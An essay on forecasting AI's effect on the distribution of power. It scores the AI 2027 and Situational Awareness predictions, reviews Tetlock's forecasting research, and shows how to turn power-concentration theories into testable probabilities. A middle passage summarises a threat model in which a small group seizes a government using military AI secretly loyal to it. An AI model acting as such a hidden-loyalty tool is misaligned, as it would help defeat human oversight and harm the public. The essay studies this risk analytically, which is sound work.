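U.S. export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, but nobody can say by how many months. China was behind before the controls began in October 2022 and is still behind, and nobody can observe how it would have done if it could buy all the chips it wanted. Forecasts about the next step are easy to check. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027, and defined that level as a score of 160 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

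### Two scenarios with dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" and expected governments to take over AI development. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that American officials would seem inattentive, as they did before the Second World War and covid, until a few more jumps in AI capability got their attention. "One way or another," he writes, the US government "will be at the helm", and the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks himself. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

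*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, tells a more detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research and pulls ahead of its rivals. China is short of chips, so in mid-2026 its government begins to nationalise AI research around one company, DeepCent, and to send most new chips to a single huge site. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and the American government becomes more involved.

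Both forecasts depend on the same kind of mechanism, in which rivalry between states makes AI too important to leave to companies as it becomes more powerful. Even if this mechanism is real, government control could take much longer to develop than the technology, because a government has to recognize how important AI has become, agree on a plan and get it through courts and legislatures.

The AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", grades its own work with unusual care. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen about 27 months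 after it.

That is a good result for such an ambitious forecast. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had thought the scenario far-fetched and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close". But we can learn almost nothing about power from the speed figure. Of the 15 predictions in the February grading, seven were about compute, and the rest covered things like test scores, revenue and how much AI speeds up programming. A forecaster could do well on all 15 and still be wrong about who controls the technology.

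The claims about leadership and control need a table of their own:

| Claim | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: other AI companies are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | Late 2025 | Wrong. The lead among American companies was 0 to 2 months |
| *AI 2027*: China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute | Mid-2026 | Still a reasonable estimate, according to the project |
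| *AI 2027*: the best Chinese developer is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Basically right |
| *AI 2027*: China starts to nationalise AI research and concentrate its chips | Mid-2026 | Had not happened by August, as far as the project knew |
| *AI 2027*: the leader can keep out top criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Not met, in the project's view |
| "Situational Awareness": key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | June 2026 | Impossible to judge from public evidence |
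| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon starts contracting the leader directly | Late 2026 | Happened in 2025, with four companies |
| *AI 2027*: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | End of 2026 | Open until 31 December |
| *AI 2027*: China steals the leader's best model | February 2027 | Open |
| "Situational Awareness": a US government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open |

The project described China's position correctly, but so far its forecast of what the Chinese government would do has been wrong. Lifland and colleagues call the section on China's awakening "more of a miss". They say they aren't China experts, but would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects. One index suggests that Chinese models are only four months behind American ones. They doubt the gap is that small, because China would then have an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview,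 and they didn't think it had one.

The prediction about the leading American company is hard to grade. The scenario used a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, so it made no prediction about which company would lead. One reader of the February grading objected that different companies were now ahead in different areas, and asked which of them was supposed to have the lead of 0 to 2 months. By the autumn, the company in first place was changing within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a single leader like OpenBrain.

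Aschenbrenner's claim about leaks, quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), had a clear deadline of 12 to 24 months but no way to tell whether it had come true. Successful spying leaves no public record, and people could argue for years about which discoveries were "key AGI breakthroughs".

By contrast, Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast looked worse in March 2026 than it did by July. He had extrapolated that a single large technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. In March, three months before that deadline, *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation carried out mostly by Anthropic's Claude, called this his clearest miss because the highest available figure was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. Because that total combines two companies, the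 forecast was probably still too high, but by much less.

The project's forecasters have mostly brought their dates forward again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. But since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters state this assumption openly, and it makes their forecasts clearer, but the forecasts no longer cover when governments will step in, which Aschenbrenner was trying to predict.

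### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States had no government-run AGI project. A two-year scorecard (2026) of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* essays found that national-security agencies were becoming more involved in AI, and marked his prediction of such a project as open. The government influenced AI developers mainly by buying from them and regulating exports. It could drop Anthropic as a supplier and sign with OpenAI, but it did not run either company.

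Congress was considering more direct powers. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. On 3 December legislators were still discussing whether to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill.

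Even the stronger proposals fall far short of merging laboratories under government command. But Aschenbrenner left "a lot of flux" in how the government would take control. If Congress gives officials the power to stop a model's release, his defenders could say he was right, and his critics could answer that companies still choose what to build, own the results and keep the profits. A fair test would require specifying in advance who must be able to overrule whom. A government veto over releases would be one threshold, and government ownership of the leading laboratory would be a much higher one.

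The United States and China were also holding talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account of the meeting said that AI should always remain under human control. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

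"AI 2027" predicts that the race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or one side's effective surrender. The talks make a deal seem somewhat more plausible, but they have not yet limited how many chips either country may use or what its companies may train. The new American rule on rented chips took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting.

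## How experts with strong theories forecast

Burnham, Lee and Aschenbrenner are well known because many people read their bold theories, so they may not be typical of experts who reason from one strong idea. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a much larger group. For about twenty years he asked specialists to forecast political and economic events, waited for the outcomes, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

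WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports totals of 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions by 2003. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the number of predictions at about 28,000 in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The smaller figure is probably the number of questions, since the experts usually gave a probability to each of three possible answers, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying within its recent range. The experts were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and Tetlock promised them anonymity.

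He scored them on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration isn't enough, because someone who gives every outcome its long-run average frequency can be well calibrated without telling us anything new. Discrimination measures whether forecasters give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't.

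Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which would give all three answers the same probability. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than the chimpanzee, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models, which predict a quantity from its past values and those of related quantities, beat everyone. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they won by a wide margin.

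### One big idea or many small ones

The experts' accuracy depended on their style of thinking, and very little on their political ideology, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", after an ancient Greek line quoted by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which says that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combined ideas from many sources, had more doubts and, Gardner and Tetlock write, tended to say "however" where hedgehogs said "moreover".

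Hedgehogs, the experts who relied on one big theory, forecast much worse than random guessing would have. Foxes, who drew on many ideas, did slightly better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than a rule that predicted more of the same. The two groups differed more in how they revised their views. Tetlock asked the experts in advance how strongly various outcomes would count for or against their views, then used their answers to calculate how much they should change their minds once they knew the result. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes made about 59 percent of that change and hedgehogs 19 percent.

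Suppose an expert gives a theory a probability of 0.8. Something then happens that had a 20 percent chance if the theory is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false. The new probability should be

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

That is a fall of 30 points. A typical fox would fall by about 18 points, to 0.62, and a typical hedgehog by about 6, to 0.74. Some hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction, much as Burnham did when he counted the German invasion of Russia as a confirmation. Experts whose forecasts failed often told Tetlock that they had only got the timing wrong, which was also Burnham's excuse.

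Overconfidence is costly even for someone whose theory contains real knowledge. The Brier score, which Tetlock used in a later tournament, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Imagine two forecasters who both pick the right answer out of three half the time. One gives that answer 90 percent and splits the rest equally, while the other gives it 50 percent:

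| Probability for the favourite answer | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.015 | 1.715 | 0.865 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 33.3% (the chimpanzee) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both forecasters are right more often than the chimpanzee, which would be right only a third of the time. The confident one still scores worse, and would have to be right about 62 percent of the time to match the chimpanzee's score. *Expert Political Judgment* also reports that hedgehogs predicted too much change. Structural theories of power are especially prone to that error, because people rarely write books arguing that the same people will stay in charge.

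### Is the test fair to a theory?

The economist Bryan Caplan, who praised the book highly in *Tackling Tetlock*, has argued that it understates how much experts know, because Tetlock left out questions they would have found too easy. This is a good reason not to take the chimpanzee comparison literally, and Tetlock's experts did easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But the difficulty of the questions can't readily explain why foxes beat hedgehogs, since Tetlock asked both groups the same kinds of questions.

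The time horizon is a more serious problem for applying the results to theories like Marx's. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes Tetlock's later tournament, which an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions were mostly about events between one month and one year ahead. Some questions in the original study covered five years or more, and on those the worst forecasters were hedgehogs with extreme views predicting events in their own field. But nobody has scored hundreds of fifty-year forecasts, and a mechanism that works over fifty years may have no visible effect over five. The economist John Cochrane made a similar point about economic trends in the Cato Unbound debate, arguing that short-run surprises swamp the slow movements that economists can predict.

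Whether a failed five-year forecast counts against a theory about decades depends on what the theory's author claimed. Burnham thought the change was already well advanced and predicted the next events, so his failed predictions count against him. Because Trammell and Patel's theory has no dates, it can't be tested this way, but it also can't help anyone decide what to do before 2030.

Cochrane's main defence of hedgehogs was that Tetlock had tested unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next year. Cochrane thought that a few firm principles work better for conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to unemployment if the government adopts a particular policy. His example was Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. In the 1970s many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

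Most structural theories of AI are conditional in this sense, so if Cochrane is right, Tetlock's results are much less damaging to them. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock replied that the idea deserved a test but they doubted it. They knew of almost no evidence that experts predict changes of policy or regime, which are usually the conditions, better than they predict what follows. A forecaster can also explain away a failed forecast by saying the government didn't adopt quite the right policy.

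The economist Robin Hanson suggested scoring only the conditional forecasts whose conditions come true. This would work, but if each condition has a one in four chance of being met, a study needs four times as many forecasts to get the same number of results. Cheap AI forecasters might make that possible. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

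The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita defended combining the two styles. He gathers facts from many specialists, like a fox, then puts them into a single game-theory model that calculates how people will respond to one another. In *Judging Judgment* he argues that some such models have beaten expert judgement. This agrees with Tetlock's finding about statistical models.

One of Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts was directly about power. He says he told an investment firm in May 2010 that Hosni Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement in the coming year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell in February 2011, so the direction and timing were good. But the army took over first, and the Brotherhood's candidate became president only in June 2012. Bueno de Mesquita made the forecast in private and reports no probability. Hanson also complained that the contests Bueno de Mesquita's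 method had won were not open to a wide range of foxes.

### The pull of a good story

A strong theory also makes it easy to tell a detailed story about the future, and in 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed how such stories affect people's probability estimates. The previous summer they had recruited 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

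Adding the invasion can only lower the probability, yet the analysts rated the longer version more than three times as likely. A similar question about oil gave a smaller effect, as did one that Tversky and Kahneman put to Canadian students:

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Superpowers suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
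| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent (cause: a dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge how likely the effect would be given the cause, and forget to allow for the chance that the cause never happens. In another experiment that supports this, they asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second description. The share making this error fell to 29 percent when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

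Each analyst in the Istanbul study saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the comparison doesn't show which group was nearer the truth. Analysts who saw the shorter question may have given estimates that were too low because they couldn't think of a reason for a break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

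Foxes can also forecast badly. In experiments reported in the same 2005 book, Tetlock asked experts to imagine many detailed ways in which events could unfold. Foxes raised their probabilities more than hedgehogs did, sometimes so much that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. A hedgehog can dismiss any scenario that doesn't fit the theory, while an open-minded reader of a scenario like "AI 2027" may give some credence to every development in it.

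### Forecasts of AI progress

On this evidence, a cautious forecaster would distrust vivid stories and expect less change than theorists predict, but that approach has produced poor forecasts of AI capabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, usually among the most accurate 2 percent in a given year. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across those tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and specialists 24.6 percent.

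In 2025 the institute started a panel that regularly questions computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Late that year, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But the test had only fifteen problems, as one reader pointed out, so solving a few more raises the score sharply. The model had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

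The result was clearer in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts like these, including his own, with 18 months of events:

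| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
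| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months took between six and eighteen months.

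Todd's scoring is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. The misses are also less independent than they look. Test scores, task lengths and revenue all rose faster than expected partly because AI progress sped up after 2024, so a forecaster who didn't foresee the speedup would have missed on nearly everything. The table is strong evidence that people underestimated AI in this period, but weaker evidence that superforecasters are poor judges or that company leaders are good ones.

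### Which trends to trust

Distrusting trends is poor general advice, though Orwell blamed Burnham for predicting that whatever was happening would continue. In Tetlock's study, simply extrapolating current trends beat the average expert, and since 2025 the people who trusted the trend in AI most have forecast most accurately.

It is also unclear what it means for a trend to continue. Suppose AI can now handle tasks that take a person an hour, up from half an hour six months ago. In another 18 months it will handle

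- 1 hour, if ability stays where it is
- 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 hours, if it keeps gaining half an hour every six months
- 1 × 2³ = 8 hours, if it keeps doubling every six months

All three forecasts extend something from the past. Todd thinks he went wrong partly in how he did this, because he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. He also placed many early forecasts halfway between the slower growth before 2024 and the faster growth after it, but the faster growth continued.

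Past data can help forecasters decide which trends in AI capability and revenue to extend, because both are measured regularly. Researchers run the same tests on each new model, and companies record their sales. Thousands of people are also working to keep both rising. Power has no comparable record, and when one group gains it, others have a reason to resist. American industrial concentration rose until voters and courts turned against the trusts, and no one could have told from market shares up to 1900 when that would happen.

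A good revenue forecast can still miss a shift in power. The superforecasters' prediction of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was modestly too low, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the same period. Even a perfect forecast of the total would have given no warning of this, because the total doesn't show how revenue is split between the two companies.

Expectations make the problem worse. Cochrane points out that if people knew a bank run would happen tomorrow, they would withdraw their money today. Uprisings work in a similar way. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to a person who waits for 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who waits for one is replaced by someone who waits for two, the first person riots alone. A survey would find almost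 identical levels of anger in the two crowds, so measuring the average more accurately would hardly help a forecaster.

### What the panels asked about power

Tetlock's original study included questions about political power, such as which party would win a presidential election. The AI panels have come closest to that topic with questions about wealth, wages and company size.

The fullest answers are in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and several hundred members of the public. They forecast the share of American wealth that the richest tenth of households would own, which was 71.2 percent in 2023. They also forecast it for a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.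 The median answers were:

| | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| AI experts | 72.9% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 75% |

All three groups expect wealth to become more concentrated, but nobody can score their forecasts until 2030 at the earliest. The share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households is also a weak measure of extreme concentration. That tenth is about 13 million households, and if a hundred of them took half of what the others in that tenth own, the share would not change.

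Economists expected workers to receive 54.3 percent of output in 2030, and 45 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Trammell, who helped write the survey report, has argued that labour's share would fall towards zero under full automation, so the typical economist evidently expects something to keep it well above zero. The official American figure for the second quarter of 2026, 52.8 percent, is already below the forecast for 2030. But the survey used a starting figure of about 55.5 percent for 2025, so it may have used a slightly different measure.

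Karger and colleagues statistically separated two sources of disagreement among experts and found that they disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of power, the rapid progress Todd describes will not settle the argument, because people who agree on what AI can do will still disagree about who gains it. However, the sample may not represent the profession well, since only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey.

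The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's panel has also asked about AI's overall impact on society, but that impact could be good or bad regardless of who holds power. A more revealing question asked panellists when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2032, and superforecasters by the end of 2033. Fifteen people or fewer would then be running three of these businesses, worth at least $30 billion in total, but they might still have little power over anyone if they rented their AI from a developer that could cut them off.

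## How to state a theory of power so that it can be tested

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people who forecast the course of history had misunderstood how science makes predictions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most predictions in the natural sciences are conditional.

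Astronomers can predict the next eclipse unconditionally. According to Popper, they can do this because they have conditional laws and know that the conditions hold, since the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Human societies are not isolated and do not repeat themselves this way. A historical trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change, and the future also depends on discoveries not yet made.

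Popper concluded that a predictive science of history was impossible. That seems too strong for forecasts that come with probabilities. Nobody in 2018 could have described ChatGPT, but a forecaster could have allowed some chance of a breakthrough that would favour the United States. Popper's distinction is still useful because it shows what most structural theories of AI leave out. Their mechanism supplies the "if X, then Y". A forecaster also has to estimate how likely X is, and how likely Y is without it:

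P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + P(not X) × P(Y if not X)

### A theory without numbers

The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration offers a good theory to convert into forecasts, because it sets out both the causal steps and the reasons the theory might be wrong. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote it as an introduction to the problem.

Hadshar argues that if AI can do most jobs, owners of capital gain at the expense of workers, and a few people can carry out projects that used to need thousands (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak). The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals. Economic power could then become political power. A small group might seize a government using military AI secretly loyal to the group, become rich enough to bypass governments, or confuse the public so much that nobody organises against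 it. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Hadshar said she worried most about several of these happening together. The new rulers would then be hard to remove, since people whose work has no economic value can't win anything by striking.

The profile also describes how power could stay spread out. AI might not speed up AI research much, in which case rivals would catch up. Competition might give ordinary customers very capable models. Voters and regulators might respond in time. People who want to seize power might not trust AI to obey them.

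Hadshar includes a story with dates. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government puts all American AI development under a council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company control what the council's members see and hear. Hadshar calls the story very stylised and says things could go many other ways, so it would be unfair to mark her theory wrong if nothing like this happens in 2029.

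Without the story, however, the profile gives no date for extreme concentration and no probability beyond "high enough to be very concerning". It is also uncertain who would hold power, as Hadshar described outcomes in the interview ranging from rule by a handful of people to rule by a fairly broad set of organisations. The numbers in the conversion below are illustrative and are not hers.

### Choosing what to count

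A forecast needs to specify one kind of power and one unit for measuring it. For economic power, the unit could be a company's revenue as a percentage of world output. Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in about 0.6 percent, so a forecast could be that some AI company will pass 2 percent by 2035. Revenue overstates a retailer's importance, because most of the money goes to its suppliers, but we at least know its current level.

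Whether concentration is rising or falling can depend on the area measured. Akimitsu cites research that found rising concentration in national product markets between 1990 and 2014, but falling concentration in local ones. Both can happen when a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one shop, because the chain's national share grows while the existing shop gains a competitor.

Political power is harder to count. The refusal rates that Martorell and colleagues measured in language models affect whether a small group could do without human accomplices, but they don't show whether power becomes concentrated. A more direct test would be whether decisions against the leading group take effect. For example, one could forecast that the US government will comply within 90 days with every Supreme Court ruling that restricts its use of AI.

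### Probabilities for links, winners and dates

Hadshar's view that the dangers reinforce one another can be turned into a number. Suppose a few organisations already control the best AI. If they can keep the public confused, a small group has a 50 percent chance of gaining political control, and if they can't, it has a 10 percent chance. If the chance that they can confuse the public is 40 percent, then the overall chance of political control is

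0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

The other links need probabilities too, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI can do most office and research work by 2035 | 0.60 |
| A few organisations control the best systems | 0.50 |
| A small group gains political control | 0.26 |
| Nobody reverses this within twenty years | 0.50 |

The product is about 0.04. A full estimate would add the chance of reaching the same result by other paths, such as a coup that needs much less automation. Readers who think 4 percent is far too low or too high can now say which link they disagree with.

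Forecasters should assign separate probabilities to who gains power. If power does concentrate this way, a forecaster might give company executives a 40 percent chance of holding it, government leaders 35 percent, and a coalition of both 25 percent. With a 4 percent chance of such concentration, the probability that company executives end up in charge is 0.04 × 0.4, or under 2 percent. If government leaders take power instead, the forecaster was right to worry about concentration but wrong about which group was most likely to gain from it.

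A date should also be a spread rather than a single year. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, its chance of happening is

- within 3 years: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27
- within 10 years: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Stating a yearly chance lets us calculate how much a quiet period counts against the theory. If a rival theory puts the yearly chance at 2 percent, and both theories seem equally credible at first, the first theory's credibility falls from 50 to 44 percent after three years without the event, and to 30 percent after ten. After three years, its supporters can reasonably say that the event is only late, but that excuse gets weaker every year. In Hadshar's theory, the yearly chance would probably rise as AI improves, so the calculation would be longer, but the method is the same.

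The exact wording of the event can move the forecast date by decades. The 80,000 Hours profile cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that human labour would be fully automated by 2116. Experts have often underestimated AI, so both dates may be much too late, but the 69-year gap is still strange because every occupation consists of tasks.

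### The reaction and the rival

Hadshar expects people who have power today, including voters and the media, to fight hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening. A theorist who doesn't forecast this reaction can later blame it for any failed prediction. The reaction could be forecast with two questions. If one developer passes 40 percent of worldwide AI revenue, will American or European competition authorities open a formal case against it within two years? If they do, will its share be lower five years later? Someone who expects regulators to try and fail might give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The questions need separate probabilities because a law can pass long before it works, as the Sherman Act did.

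Testing the theory also requires a rival theory and a question on which the two disagree. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, 2014) proposed using forecasting contests to test the competing views behind policy debates in this way. For AI, the rival could be the view that trailing companies keep catching up and customers spread their spending. The two theories disagree about whether one company will receive most of that spending. Both predict better models, higher revenue and more data centres, so those outcomes would not help to decide between them.

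### One question worked through

Let theory A be that scale and automated research allow one developer to pull away, and theory B that its rivals keep up. The question is whether one developer will receive more than half of worldwide revenue from AI model access in 2028. Theory A implies a probability of 0.70 and theory B 0.25, and both start out equally credible. (In 2025 the largest supplier had about 40 percent of business spending, by one investor's estimate.)

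The question still needs a resolution criterion. "Model access" could include subscriptions and payments for using a model through other software, and exclude chips, advertising and consulting. Revenue should count toward the developer whose model was used, even if another company sold the access. The forecasters would also need to name a source, such as audited accounts plus a particular research firm's estimates for private companies, and a date, say 30 June 2029.

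Some companies count all sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while others count only the part they keep. This choice could decide whether the leading developer has more than half of all developers' revenue. Suppose the leader sells $60 billion of access directly and $50 billion through cloud companies, which keep $15 billion of that. Its rivals sell $100 billion directly. The leader's share is 52 percent (110 ÷ 210) if revenue includes everything customers pay, but 49 percent (95 ÷ 195) if it includes only what developers keep.

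For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version of the Brier score is

(probability of yes − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the worst possible score is 1. (Adding up the squared gaps for both answers doubles the result but doesn't change the ranking.) If the answer is no, theory A scores 0.70² = 0.49 and theory B scores 0.25² ≈ 0.06.

The scores show which forecast was closer, but not how much to believe each theory afterwards. For that, multiply each theory's starting credibility by the probability it gave to what happened, then divide by the total. After a "no",

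A = (0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.29

| | Score after "no" | Score after "yes" | Credibility after "no" | Credibility after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.49 | 0.09 | 29% | 74% |
| Theory B | 0.06 | 0.56 | 71% | 26% |

Supporters of theory A should publish the 29 and the 74 before 2028, because these figures show how far each answer would change their minds. They should also list any exceptions in advance. For example, if they think a government break-up of the leading developer would make the test unfair, they can say that a break-up cancels the question. Burnham listed no exceptions before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, so he was free to count the invasion as a success for his theory.

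### Why one answer settles little

A theory at 29 percent is still a serious possibility. Even if 0.70 is the right probability, the answer will be no three times in ten, and theory B will then get the better score by luck.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a single failed test almost never overturns a major scientific theory. Karl Popper's favourite example of a decisive test was the discovery of Neptune, which the astronomer Johann Galle found where calculations from Newton's theory had predicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed something else, such as the atmosphere or unseen asteroids.

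They would have been right to do so, because Newton's theory had a long record of success. Theories of AI and power have no comparable record, so their supporters have much less reason to look for an asteroid. But Lakatos's point still explains why a theory should be tested on many questions. Each "no" on a question like this one multiplies the odds on theory A by 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. Five such answers on independent questions would reduce the odds to about 1 percent of their starting value.

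Real questions are rarely independent. Whether one developer has half the revenue, the most users, the highest profits, the largest valuation and the fewest serious rivals may all depend on whether it released an outstanding model that year. If the five answers always came out the same, they would count as only one, and theory A would stay at 29 percent. For cases in between, a rough guide is

effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

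Five questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent questions (5 ÷ 3), which leaves theory A near 18 percent. Questions about different links and years are better than five questions about the same market.

### A window that closes in 2027

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong is much more specific than the 80,000 Hours profile. The forum rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so its numbers deserve little weight, but it is a useful test of the procedure. The writer simulates a race between AI companies and the society that might restrain them. The public takes about a year and a half to recognise mass unemployment as a crisis, and legislation takes another two and a half years. Lobbying then weakens the laws. If laws have half of their full strength and lobbying cancels 85 percent of that, what remains is

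0.5 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.075

In the base case, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The companies reach 60 percent of what the writer calls "power share" in 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on whose job-loss forecast the simulation uses.

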